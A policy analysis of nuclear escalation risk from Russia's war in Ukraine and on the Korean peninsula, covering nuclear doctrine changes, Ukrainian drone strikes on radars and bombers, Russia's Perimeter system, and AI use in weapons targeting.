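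The most serious scare came that autumn. Ukraine's army broke through near Kharkiv in September, and Russian troops around the city of Kherson had a wide river behind them. Putin declared four occupied regions part of Russia and promised to defend them by all available means. In *A Russian Nuclear Strike on Ukraine Is Not a Threat* (2022), published in mid-October, Pavel Podvig found the alarm understandable but did not yet regard a strike as a real threat. Podvig is an independent analyst who runs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project in Geneva.

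The US government was more worried. President Joe Biden said in October that the world faced the prospect of "Armageddon" for the first time since the Cuban missile crisis. According to Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024), US intelligence raised its estimate of the chance of Russian nuclear use from 5% to 10%, and then to 50% if Ukraine surrounded the roughly 30,000 Russian troops at Kherson. The New York Times later reported a similar CIA estimate for a Ukrainian breakthrough that threatened Crimea. William Burns, who ran the CIA at the time, said in 2024 that the risk had been genuine.

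People often quote the 50% without its condition, that Russian troops were encircled. If the chance of an encirclement was, say, one in five, the chance of nuclear use by that route was 10%. The encirclement never happened, because Russia pulled its troops back across the river in November, largely intact. The lack of a nuclear strike is therefore weak evidence about whether the estimate was right.

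Some of the public alarm had a weaker basis. In the October 2022 podcast *Another Crazy Train*, Lewis and Stein attacked reports of a "nuclear weapons convoy" heading for Ukraine, which they blamed on bad analysis of open sources. Moscow also toned down its rhetoric quickly, as *How credible is Russia's evolving nuclear doctrine?* from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) notes. Chinese and Indian leaders are widely thought to have pressed Putin to hold back, according to *Why Russia Is Changing Its Nuclear Doctrine Now* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

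In November 2024 Putin signed a new version of the Basic Principles, the document that lists the conditions under which Russia would consider using nuclear weapons. The table compares it with the 2020 version.

| Condition | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles launched at Russia or its allies | Included | Included |
| Attack with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction | On Russia or its allies | Also on Russian forces or facilities abroad |
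| Attack on sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response | Included | Included |
| Conventional aggression | If it threatens the existence of the state | If it creates "a critical threat" to the "sovereignty and (or) territorial integrity" of Russia or Belarus |
| Mass air attack | Not listed | "Massive launch (take-off)" of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons that cross the Russian border |

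Both new clauses fit the war in Ukraine. Russia claims Crimea and the four annexed regions as its own, so a Ukrainian advance there could count as a threat to its territorial integrity. The air-attack clause mentions drones, the weapon Ukraine uses most against targets inside Russia. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Eyeball to eyeball* (2024), an interview with Podvig, notes in its introduction that Moscow could now technically answer a drone attack with a nuclear weapon. Under another change, which Putin had announced that September, Russia would treat an attack supported by a nuclear power as a joint attack, according to The World's *Putin lowers the bar for nuclear strike* (2024). Russia could therefore treat the United States, Britain and France as joint attackers if they supported a Ukrainian attack.

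Two days after the new doctrine came out, Russia fired a new ballistic missile with several conventional warheads at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In a speech, Putin linked the strike to Russia's nuclear capabilities and threatened the states helping Ukraine hit targets deep inside Russia. According to a summary in the Kyiv Post, the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, took the speech as evidence that Moscow's threats remained largely rhetorical.

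### Nuclear threats in 2025 and 2026

By late 2025 Russia's nuclear threats seemed to have less effect on Washington. President Donald Trump imposed his first major sanctions on Russia that October and cancelled a planned summit in Budapest, according to *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*. On 26 October Russia announced a successful test of Burevestnik, a nuclear-propelled cruise missile. The Jamestown Foundation's *Nuclear Means Come to Front of Putin's Long-War Strategy* describes the test as an attempt to revive the summit and says Trump appeared to shrug off the test.

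The reports of August 2026 were different, because they concerned private conversations. On 26 August Bloomberg reported, citing sources close to the Kremlin, that a growing number of Russian officials believed Putin could eventually use tactical nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Such weapons have a shorter range and usually a lower yield than those aimed at another country's cities or missile silos. The officials were predicting what Putin might do, not planning it. Bloomberg saw no sign of preparations, according to Meduza's *Kremlin sources tell Bloomberg that Putin is preparing to escalate the war* (2026). The sources also said that Moscow increasingly viewed Ukrainian strikes as attacks by NATO states, because those states supply the weapons and intelligence.

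In October the exiled Russian journalist Mikhail Zygar gave a similar account. His sources said that even liberals in Russia now discussed a nuclear option "daily" as a way to end the war. *Will Russia Drop A Nuclear Bomb To End The War With Ukraine?* (Ward and Zygar, 2026) presents this as speculation. The account is weak evidence about Putin's intentions, but it does suggest that the idea has spread beyond the extreme nationalists who used to promote it.

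Dmitry Medvedev, the former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote in an article published in the *Moscow Journal of International Law* on 23 November that NATO and Ukraine had "already created situations in which Russia considers the possibility of launching a nuclear strike" (Sanders, 2026, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*). He also wrote, though Sanders's headline omits this, that Moscow had not yet seen a "direct necessity" to use nuclear weapons. ISW stressed this qualification in its assessment of the same day, which a Ukrainian news site summarised in *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари* (2026). ISW believes the Kremlin regularly uses Medvedev to spread nuclear threats, this time to make Western governments stop Ukraine's drone and missile strikes on Russia.

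Three days later Dmitry Polyansky, Russia's envoy to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, accused NATO of rehearsing "a direct path to nuclear war" in exercises near Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In the same week Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and one of his negotiators, praised Putin's restraint, saying that Putin had "agreed not to use nuclear weapons" and had assured the Americans that he did not intend to. Nobody has independently confirmed the assurance, as Lemon (2026) points out in *Russian Diplomat Warns Nuclear War 'Inching Closer' With NATO*. Even if sincere, it describes only Putin's intentions in late 2026 and would not bind him after a defeat.

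Re: Russia (2024), an analysis project run by Russian scholars abroad, separates crisis statements, which Putin himself often makes after military setbacks, from the steady background threats of hawks such as Medvedev, which are aimed more at Russians. By that distinction, most of the public threats of November 2026 were background threats. Putin's own statements and any movement of warheads out of storage would be better warning signs than another article by Medvedev.

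### Strikes on radars and bombers

Most of the AI in Ukraine's drones is used only to fly the last stretch to the target after jamming cuts the pilot's video link. The pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works, and an onboard computer then follows the target's shape in the camera image. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, a hit takes about a fifth as many drones. Long-range drones have to navigate for hundreds of kilometres while Russia jams satellite signals, so some compare their camera images with stored images of the ground.

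In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two stations of Russia's early-warning network. The first, near Armavir in southern Russia, has two large Voronezh radars that can detect ballistic missiles thousands of kilometres away and cover the southern approaches, including the Mediterranean and the Middle East. Commercial satellite images showed damage and debris at one of the radar buildings, but outsiders could not tell whether the radar had stopped working or for how long. A few days later a drone flew more than 1,500 km to a similar station near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan, where images showed no clear damage to the radar.

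A Ukrainian official told the Washington Post that the aim was to reduce Russia's ability to track Ukrainian military activity in the south. An American official replied that the radars had not supported the war, and Washington told Kyiv it was concerned. The American view is more convincing for drones, since a radar built to spot missiles high above the horizon is poorly suited to finding small aircraft near the ground. But the radar might detect a ballistic missile fired from Ukraine, which would give Kyiv a conventional reason to attack the radar. This is the kind of entanglement Johnson describes, but here the two allies also disagreed about what the radar was for.

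SIPRI's researchers count strikes on early-warning radar among the uses of AI-enabled drones, but Ukraine has not explained what the software did in the attacks on the radars at Armavir and Orsk. The software may have mattered little, because a drone with working navigation and the right coordinates can find a stationary radar the size of an apartment block. Moscow's visible response was verbal. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator and former head of the space agency, blamed the United States, and Russia made no nuclear move that outsiders could detect. However, Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine, then in force, already listed attacks that would disrupt a nuclear response among the conditions for possible nuclear use.

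The attack on the bomber bases was much larger. Over about 18 months, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, smuggled drones into Russia for an operation it called Spider's Web, hiding them under the roofs of wooden cabins carried on lorries. On 1 June 2025 the roofs opened by remote control near four air bases, from Murmansk in the Arctic to Irkutsk in Siberia, and 117 drones took off. The targets included Tu-95 heavy bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles and form part of Russia's long-range nuclear force alongside missiles on land and in submarines, and Tu-22M3 bombers, which have a shorter range but can also carry nuclear weapons. Both types had been firing conventional missiles at Ukraine, so Kyiv had an obvious conventional military reason to attack them.

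Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, about a third of Russia's cruise-missile carriers. American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten. Satellite images showed roughly a dozen wrecked or badly damaged planes, which is closer to the American figure. Russia cannot replace the lost planes because it no longer builds either type.

People did most of the planning and flying in this operation. Planners chose the bases and the aircraft, and pilots in Ukraine flew the drones over Russian mobile-phone networks. The SBU said that when some drones lost their signal, they switched to AI and followed a planned route to their targets. According to Ukrainian accounts, engineers had used old Soviet bombers in a museum to train the software to recognise an aircraft and its weak points. AI therefore probably increased the number of hits, but the operation's success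 depended more on getting lorries full of drones close to the runways unnoticed.

Russia called the attack terrorism. After a phone call with Putin, Trump said Putin had told him "very strongly" that he would have to respond. On 6 June Russia launched more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles at Ukrainian cities, though it had carried out similar raids before. Keith Kellogg, then Trump's envoy for Ukraine, warned that attacking part of a country's nuclear force raises the risk because nobody knows how the other side will react.

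Ukraine's blows to Russia's conventional position grew heavier in 2026. In November it cut the road bridge that links Russia to Crimea. It first spent weeks destroying radars, jamming equipment and air defences, then sent drones and missiles in waves, according to Hill (2026), in *Ukraine Update*. The road span fell on the second night, but trains continued to cross the damaged rail bridge slowly. On 22 November seven Ukrainian sea drones launched from a mother ship sank a Russian corvette near Benghazi in Libya, according to Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 23, 2026* (2026). Neither target was part of Russia's strategic nuclear force, but the bridge led to Crimea, which Putin regards as Russian and whose loss the CIA had once considered a likely trigger for nuclear use. Russia again responded conventionally. By 3 December it had struck Ukrainian cities in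 daytime on three consecutive days as it stepped up its campaign against Kyiv, according to Bern (2026), in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026*.

### How such strikes could lead to nuclear use

The radar attack could have been dangerous during a crisis between Russia and NATO. If drones disabled the Armavir station during such a crisis and a Russian satellite then reported a missile launch in the Mediterranean, the General Staff would have no radar covering that direction to check the report. It would have to either wait for an explosion or advise Putin on the basis of one sensor. It might also suspect that the United States had disabled the radar to prepare for a first strike, and so see the damage itself as evidence of an attack.

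In the false-alarm example, a second independent sensor cut false alarms from one in a thousand checks to one in a million. Destroying a radar removes most of that protection, but only in the direction the radar watches. In May 2024 the chain of events stopped early. At most one of the two radars at Armavir was out of action, no satellite is known to have reported a launch, and Russia had no particular reason to expect American missiles.

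A misread drone swarm could set off a different sequence. Hundreds of drones cross the border at night, some flying like cruise missiles, while jamming degrades the radar picture. Track-sorting software mislabels part of the formation as Western cruise missiles. Moscow then receives a report of a mass air attack by a nuclear power, which meets a condition in Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine. An adviser suggests using nuclear weapons before the missiles hit command posts or air bases.

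Mass drone raids have become routine. Russia's defence ministry has often reported shooting down more than a hundred drones in a night. An officer who sees a large formation coming from Ukraine has good reason to think it is another Ukrainian raid, even if software labels it as something else. Most long-range drones are also slow and carry small warheads, so Russia loses little by waiting to see where they go. The danger would be greater if the same formation appeared from an unusual direction, such as the Baltic, during a confrontation with NATO, because Russia would have less experience of such flights and more reason to suspect a NATO attack.

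Read literally, the air-attack clause in Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine did not cover Spider's Web, the most successful drone attack of the war, because the clause requires weapons to cross the Russian border and these drones took off inside Russia. On that reading, the doctrine covered the raid only if losing the bombers would disrupt a nuclear response.

The bombers that Ukraine destroyed were a small part of Russia's nuclear force, and the warheads that Russia keeps on high alert are on ballistic missiles. A similar attack on forces that Russia needs for retaliation would be more worrying. Ukraine, or another attacker copying it, might park lorries near the garrisons of mobile intercontinental missiles and train the drones' guidance software on pictures of missile launchers instead of bombers. After losing some launchers, Moscow might send the others into the forests, where they are harder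 to hit. American satellites would detect Russian nuclear missiles leaving their bases, and Washington might raise its own alert. Each side would then have reason to fear a first strike, although neither had planned one.

AI makes this version more feasible because the attacker needs fewer drones and can keep attacking when Russia shuts down the mobile network. Hitting enough of Russia's nuclear force would still be a problem, because it includes many mobile launchers at widely separated bases, as well as silos and submarines. A partial success would leave Russia angry, frightened and still able to retaliate.

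### Perimeter

Russia also has a system meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack kills its leaders. The Soviet Union put Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, into service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know comes from former Soviet officers, especially Valery Yarynich, who worked on nuclear command systems, and from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009). By these accounts it works as follows:

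1. In a crisis, the leadership activates the system and so gives advance permission for retaliation. In peacetime it is normally dormant.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on home territory, such as flashes, tremors, radiation and changes in air pressure.
3. The system checks whether it can still communicate with the General Staff. If it can, the generals remain in charge.
4. If the links are dead and the sensors indicate nuclear explosions, a small crew in a deep bunker can launch command rockets. These fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

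Perimeter is called semi-automatic because it has a human crew. According to Hoffman, Soviet designers considered a version without people, but the leadership rejected it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, said in a newspaper interview that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said in 2018 that it still worked and that Russia had improved it. Neither explained whether the crew still has the final say, and there is no public evidence that the system uses modern AI.

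If these descriptions are right, Ukrainian drones could not trigger Perimeter on their own, because they can cut communication lines but cannot imitate the flash, radiation and shock of a nuclear explosion. The system becomes more dangerous after nuclear use has begun. If a leader had activated it and a single nuclear weapon had exploded on Russian soil, conventional strikes that cut command links could meet the remaining condition. A few officers with little information would then have to decide whether to launch the whole arsenal.

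Yarynich thought that the Dead Hand made a mistaken launch less likely, because a president who expects retaliation to follow even a successful attack on Moscow has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning and can wait for proof. This is plausible, but only if the president trusts the system. The system also adds little deterrence if Russia's enemies do not know that it exists, and the Soviet Union kept it secret. Medvedev has since used it as an open threat, alluding to it in an online argument with Trump in July 2025. Trump said the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer to Russia.

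### Defeat and a clash with NATO

A military defeat could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons deliberately, whereas in the scenarios involving radars, drone swarms and bombers it would use them because it had misunderstood something or feared a first strike. In this scenario, Russia's front collapses, Ukrainian forces approach Crimea, and conventional strikes fail to stop them. Putin concludes that losing would end his rule. He orders one tactical nuclear strike, or a test explosion as a demonstration, and hopes that Ukraine's backers will force it to accept a ceasefire.

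Events in late 2026 brought the first step somewhat closer. The analyst who writes as Jomini of the West calculated that Russia lost more territory than it gained in each of the six weeks to 30 November, though the last week's net loss was the smallest. In *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (2026), the same analyst considers it very likely that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has run out of strength. This is one analyst's judgement, and it describes a stalled offensive, which is far from a collapse.

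Analysts disagree about whether Moscow would see defeat as a threat to the state. Dmitri Trenin, president of the Russian International Affairs Council, describes the war as existential for Russia and says that it cannot stop without achieving its main aims, as Proud (2026) reports in *Russia cannot lose*. Podvig considers the existential argument not credible, because Russia started the war and could avoid defeat by withdrawing its troops. Podvig is right about the state, since a withdrawal would leave Russia with its recognised borders and thousands of nuclear warheads. But Putin, who can order a nuclear strike on his own, might lose power.

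Alexander Gabuev, who directs the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center in Berlin, still rates the risk as extremely low. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian officials believe Putin could launch nuclear strike on Ukraine, media reports* gives his reasons from the Bloomberg article. Soldiers on today's battlefield are so spread out that a tactical nuclear weapon would achieve little, and breaking the taboo would be very damaging politically. Russia also has little incentive to go nuclear while it can still escalate with conventional missiles. The spread of drones strengthens the first point, since large groups of troops or vehicles are now attacked within minutes and armies avoid forming them. That point does not apply to a strike meant to shock governments, which needs no concentrated army as its target.

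A clash with NATO would start with fewer Russian losses but could grow faster. In one week of November 2026, three Russian missiles landed in Poland, according to Polish prosecutors, and a Ukrainian drone hit the *Sparta II*, a cargo ship that belongs to a Russian military shipping company. The ship drifted into Finnish waters. Polyansky accused NATO countries of taking part in such attacks.

Suppose another missile kills many people in Poland. Poland invokes Article 5, under which NATO members treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and allied aircraft destroy the launcher that fired it. Russia responds by striking the Polish airfields through which weapons reach Ukraine. NATO then attacks Russian missile units and air defences around Kaliningrad. Some of those units have Iskander launchers, which can fire conventional or nuclear missiles, so Russia cannot tell whether NATO is trying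 to end the conventional attacks or disarm Russia's nuclear forces in the region. Because NATO's conventional forces are stronger, Putin might use a nuclear weapon early.

AI would matter most in the middle of that sequence. NATO's planners could produce the list of launchers and radars in hours, and Russia would have little time between the first and second allied strikes to work out what the alliance wanted. People would still have to decide at each stage, and governments have stopped at the first one before. When a missile killed two people in Poland in November 2022, NATO investigated for about a day and concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. If NATO had responded faster, it could have punished Russia for a missile Russia had not fired.

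### Why Russia has not used a nuclear weapon

Podvig (2026) argues in *The limits of nuclear threats* that doctrine and foreign pressure constrained Russia. The UN General Assembly criticised the readiness order by a large majority, and Russian officials began denying any plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. They supported the denial by citing their own doctrine, which at the time required a threat to the existence of the state. Citing the doctrine allowed other governments to hold them to it.

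Diplomatic pressure on Russia grew as the war went badly for it. In June 2022 the members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons condemned all nuclear threats, and in August Russia had to defend its position at a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chinese, Indian and German leaders spoke publicly against nuclear use that autumn. In November the G20, which includes Russia, declared at its Bali summit that the use or threat of nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". Russia also officially stated that its doctrine "does not admit of expansive interpretation". Podvig sees the annexations as an attempt to get round the doctrine by turning the loss of occupied land into an existential threat. The attempt was not very convincing, because most of the world, including Russia's allies, refused to recognise the annexations.

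Podvig sees the new doctrine of 2024 as further evidence that Russian leaders knew their case was weak. They would have had less reason to add territorial integrity to the old wording if that wording had not mattered. Podvig also cites Sergey Karaganov, a prominent Russian advocate of nuclear strikes on NATO countries, who accepted in 2024 that Russia would first have to explain itself to the "World Majority", his term for non-Western states. Putin and other Russian experts had rejected Karaganov's proposal, according to CISAC.

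This account explains Russia's public statements well, but whether it explains Putin's decisions is less certain. Podvig concedes that nobody knows whether Russia was considering nuclear use in 2022. Washington was also privately warning Moscow of severe consequences, a nuclear strike offered little military advantage, and the retreat from Kherson removed the immediate emergency. Any of these could have been enough to prevent nuclear use. The doctrine is also a weak barrier in that Putin could change it with a signature, and did.

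Podvig concludes that nuclear weapons are "essentially unusable" and were not an effective means of coercion. The claim about coercion needs qualifying, because although Russia's threats did not stop Western aid, fear of escalation delayed some of it. A government that saw this might reasonably expect threats to work again. Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026) gives a simpler explanation for the threats, which is that Putin wants to intimidate others with the risk of nuclear war but does not want the war.

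Other analysts doubt that Russia will remain restrained if its position worsens. Pavel Baev, a Norway-based specialist on the Russian military, warned in *Putin attempts to shift nuclear brinksmanship* (2025) that nuclear weapons may be Putin's only way to change a war of attrition quickly. Bloomberg's August report similarly argued that the only outcome worse for Putin than continuing the war would be losing it. Prospect theory, which Johnson applied to Chinese and North Korean leaders, supports the same worry, since people facing a large loss tend to gamble.

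Five shocks in the war might have provoked nuclear use: the retreats of 2022, the radar strikes and Ukraine's invasion of the Kursk region in 2024, the bomber raid of 2025, and the destruction of the Crimean road bridge in 2026. A simple calculation that assumes each shock carried the same independent chance of nuclear use shows how little can be concluded from the record.

| Chance of nuclear use per shock | Chance of no nuclear use in five shocks |
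|---|---|
| 1% | about 95% |
| 5% | about 77% |
| 20% | about 33% |
| 50% | about 3% |

Five shocks without nuclear use are strong evidence against a 50% risk each time, but they hardly distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% one. The shocks also varied in severity, and none was as bad for Russia as losing Crimea or a large part of its army would have been. In Kursk, for example, Ukraine occupied Russian land for months but never threatened Moscow, and Russia took the land back with help from North Korean troops.

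The two explanations lead to different expectations for a worse crisis. If Podvig is right, much depends on whether China and India would object as firmly as they did in 2022. A direct NATO attack on Russian territory might make them more sympathetic to Moscow. If Gabuev's reasons matter more, the danger rises as Russia runs out of useful conventional options. Cheap, accurate drones are already reducing those options by destroying Russian bombers, air defences and supply routes. Ukraine has good reason to continue, since those bombers and supply routes support Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities.

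## Doctrine and deployed systems on the Korean peninsula

Russia still had thousands of nuclear warheads after it lost about a dozen bombers in June 2025. North Korea has about 60, and a few successful attacks could destroy many of the missiles that carry them. South Korea openly plans such attacks, and it threatens to kill the North's leaders if they use nuclear weapons. Kim Jong Un's government has responded by promising in law to retaliate with nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its command system. Both armies also want more AI, though most of the evidence about the North's AI comes from its own state media.

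### The 2022 law and the 2026 constitution

North Korea's parliament passed its law on nuclear forces on 8 September 2022. The state news agency, KCNA, published the text as *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated* (2022). The law describes the nuclear forces as defensive, requires them to stay ready, and lists five situations in which the country may use them. Three concern nuclear or conventional attacks, under way or imminent, including attacks on the leadership or on strategic military targets, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea’s Kim Jong Un vows to never give up nuclear weapons*. The other two, which are vaguer, are the need to stop a war from expanding or dragging on and a catastrophic crisis that threatens the state's existence.

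*Full text*, an analysis by the specialist site NK News, compares this with the previous law, from 2013, and concludes that the word "imminent" would allow North Korea to strike first. *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy* (2022), from the South Korean diplomatic research institute IFANS, also sees a shift from using nuclear weapons as a last resort to using them first in a conventional war. It adds that the law mostly codified what the regime had already been saying and testing that year.

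| Document | Who decides | If an enemy attacks the leadership or command system | Conditions for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 law | The supreme commander | No provision | Repelling or avenging an attack by a hostile nuclear state |
| 2022 law | Kim, with "all decisive powers" | A strike "automatically and immediately" | Five, including an imminent conventional attack |
| 2026 constitution, Article 89 | Kim, who may delegate | No provision | None listed |

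If a hostile attack endangers the nuclear command system, the provision on automatic retaliation requires a strike under an "operation plan decided in advance". The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets this as a warning against a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill the leaders or cut them off from their forces. South Korea and the United States have simulated such an attack in joint exercises. They have less reason to attempt one if killing Kim would not prevent a nuclear response.

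The law does not define "automatically". A machine might send the order, as in the version of Perimeter that Soviet leaders rejected. Officers might instead follow sealed orders without waiting to hear from Pyongyang, or a deputy might take over. The nuclear analyst Ankit Panda suggested in 2022 that a senior official might be assigned to authorise strikes if Kim died, according to The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. All of these arrangements would fit the wording, but only the first needs any automation.

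In May 2026 South Korea's government released the text of a revised North Korean constitution. Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim's main state post, and allows him to delegate the authority to use them to a nuclear command organisation. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) calls this North Korea's first mention of delegation and suggests a practical motive. One successful strike could disable the whole arsenal if only Kim can order a launch, and launchers hiding in remote areas might lose contact with Pyongyang. *Quick Take* (2026), from 38 North, a US-based site that studies North Korea, says Article 89 very probably just publicises wartime plans that have existed for years. Outsiders do not know whether Kim has delegated any of this authority.

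Article 89 contains no provision for automatic retaliation, although Fox News and Babel's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* both presented it as part of the updated constitution. The sentence that Fox News quoted comes from the 2022 law.

North Korean state media have revealed a little about actual procedures. In March 2023 KCNA reported a drill in which missile units practised switching to a nuclear counterattack. In April 2024 it reported the first exercise of a command system called "Nuclear Trigger", which used large rocket launchers. Neither report shows what a unit would do if it lost contact with Pyongyang. If all the North's warheads are in storage, as Kristensen and Korda estimate, even a field commander with delegated authority could not launch a nuclear strike until a warhead was delivered.

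### Kill Chain, missile defence and retaliation

South Korea calls its own conventional plans against the North's nuclear forces the "three-axis system".

Kill Chain is South Korea's plan to destroy North Korean missiles on the ground when a launch looks imminent. When the defence ministry introduced it in the early 2010s, it was supposed to take about 30 minutes: one minute to detect a launcher, one to identify it, three to decide and 25 to hit it. That was realistic against liquid-fuelled missiles, because crews had to spend a long time fuelling them in the open. The North's newer solid-fuel missiles are fuelled at the factory, so a crew can drive out of a tunnel and fire within minutes. South Korea must therefore strike faster, or strike earlier on weaker evidence.

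Korea Air and Missile Defence is meant to shoot down any missiles that Kill Chain missed. It uses American Patriot and South Korean Cheongung interceptors, and the United States has a longer-range THAAD battery in the country. Some of the North's short-range missiles fly low and manoeuvre, which makes them hard to intercept. Much of greater Seoul is within range of ordinary North Korean artillery.

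Under its Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation doctrine, South Korea threatens to kill the North's leaders in response to a nuclear attack. The best-known weapon for this is the Hyunmoo-5, a ballistic missile with a conventional warhead of about eight tonnes for destroying deep bunkers. Special forces have also trained for the mission. South Korea created a Strategic Command in October 2024 to control these weapons.

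South Korea distinguishes between pre-empting a launch and retaliating for one, but North Korea may not be able to tell them apart, because both could involve similar missiles and aircraft, and a command post that controls launchers may also shelter leaders.

In 2023 South Korea and the United States set up a Nuclear Consultative Group, which works on what they call conventional-nuclear integration. South Korean fighters might, for example, escort an American nuclear bomber or destroy the air defences in its way. Only the US president could order the nuclear strike. The allies began practising this integration in 2024, in tabletop exercises named Iron Mace.

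*North Korea slams US-ROK drills, accusing allies of rehearsing nuclear use* (Chung, 2026) reports that a senior official in the North's munitions industry criticised the United States and South Korea in early November 2026, during a series of statements that accused them of rehearsing nuclear use. The accusation omits that the allies say they are planning a response to a North Korean nuclear attack. But entanglement is a real problem, because a B-52 bomber can carry conventional or nuclear weapons, and a North Korean radar operator who sees one approaching with South Korean escorts cannot tell which it has on board.

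### How fear of a first strike grows

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, described in 1960 how two sides that would both prefer peace might talk themselves into attacking, because each fears that the other is about to. He called it the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In Korea it could work as follows:

1. During a crisis, North Korea moves launchers out of their bases so that they will survive an attack.
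2. South Korean satellites detect the movement. It looks like preparation for a launch, so Seoul readies its Kill Chain missiles and aircraft.
3. Pyongyang notices, and fears for its launchers and leaders. Kim sends warheads to missile units or delegates authority to fire them.
4. The allies learn that the warheads have moved. A North Korean attack would now be quicker and harder to stop, so they consider striking first.
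5. Kim expects them to think this way, and considers firing while he still can.

When Kim announced the 2022 law, he cited the South's Kill Chain as a sign that the situation was getting worse, according to Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*.

A simple formula shows how better tracking affects this process. Suppose a leader must either strike now or wait. Let *a* be the damage the leader's country suffers if it strikes first, *b* the damage if the enemy strikes first, and *q* the chance that the enemy will strike if the leader waits. Waiting leads to average damage of *q* × *b*, so striking first looks better when *q* is greater than *a* ÷ *b*. The table applies this to South Korea using invented damage figures, where 100 is the damage from a full North Korean attack with no missile defence.

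| Situation | Damage if the South strikes first | Damage if the North strikes first | Chance of attack above which striking first looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers are hard to find | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| AI helps to find most launchers | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| The same, and interceptors stop half of any attack | 15 | 50 | 30% |
| The same, but interceptors stop 90% of a small attack and half of a large one | 3 | 50 | 6% |

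Better tracking lowers the threshold from 80% to 30%, so a much less certain warning would justify an attack. Missile defence saves many lives in this example, but it doesn't make waiting more attractive. If the interceptors work best against the few missiles that survive a first strike, they make striking first even more tempting.

The United States has said that Kim's regime would not survive if it launched a nuclear attack on the United States or its allies. If Kim believes this, striking first is almost as bad for him as being struck, so it would make sense only if he were nearly certain that an attack was coming. He could become that certain by misreading the other side's moves.

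Real leaders have options that the formula leaves out, such as calling the other side, and they don't decide by average damage alone. South Korea would also have to take its ally, the United States, into account, because Americans would be among the dead if a pre-emptive strike failed.

### AI in North Korea's forces

On 17 October 2026, KCNA claimed that North Korea had tested Zam-2.0, a fast torpedo that used AI to detect targets and steer. The Associated Press report *North Korea says it tested new torpedo system with AI capabilities* (Kim Tong-hyung, 2026) notes that KCNA didn't explain what it meant by AI. Yonhap's *N. Korea tests new precision-guided torpedo using AI* (2026) reports that experts thought it could be a submarine-launched supercavitating torpedo, which travels inside a gas bubble to reduce drag. The bubble and its noise make such a torpedo hard to guide by sonar, which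 is one reason to doubt the claim. Homing torpedoes have steered themselves by sound since the Second World War, so "AI" may be a new name for fairly ordinary signal processing.

Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, made a similar claim about hypersonic missiles tested on 3 October. If true, this would matter more for nuclear risk, because North Korea wants such missiles to get past South Korean and Japanese defences. Some experts think the North is probably improving its guidance software but doubt that its weapons can pick their own targets. The South Korean military often accuses the North of exaggerating.

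Kim Jong Un's own interest in AI is easier to establish. He told the ruling party's congress in early 2026 to apply it to defence. In September he toured munitions factories and called for AI and automation as part of an effort to expand production and modernise weapons, according to the party newspaper (Reddy, 2026, *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades*). Using AI in factories is very different from using it in launch decisions. If it led to more missiles and launchers, it could even make a disarming attack on North Korea less likely to succeed.

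The drone programme has more immediate military uses. At an exhibition on 29 October, Kim demanded "absolute superiority" in drones, according to state media coverage summarised in *Kim Jong Un calls for ‘absolute superiority’ in drones* (Reddy, 2026). KCNA had already claimed in March 2025 that new attack drones carried AI. The photographs show that the drones exist, but not how well their software works.

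North Korea has also learned from the war in Ukraine. It began sending troops to Russia in October 2024, and those in the Kursk region suffered heavy losses to Ukrainian drones before they adapted. The head of Ukraine's military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia was helping North Korea make long-range attack drones. Ukrainian officials also told Reuters that North Korean ballistic missiles fired by Russia used to miss their targets by one to three kilometres but had begun landing within 50 to 100 metres. These officials had an interest in drawing attention to the partnership, but investigators could examine the missiles that fell on Ukraine.

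The improvement in the missiles' accuracy, which doesn't require AI, could be the most important lesson of the war for Korea, because North Korea says the same family of missiles can carry nuclear warheads. There is no good public evidence that Russia has given North Korea military AI software, though the North Korean soldiers who came home have seen what such software can do.

### AI in South Korean and American forces

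The hardest task in Kill Chain is finding a launcher before it fires. In November 2025 South Korea launched the last of five military reconnaissance satellites, four of which use radar and can image the ground through cloud and at night. Together the five can pass over the same place about every two hours. In that time a launcher driving at 40 km/h could travel 80 km in any direction, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 20,000 square kilometres, a sixth of North Korea.

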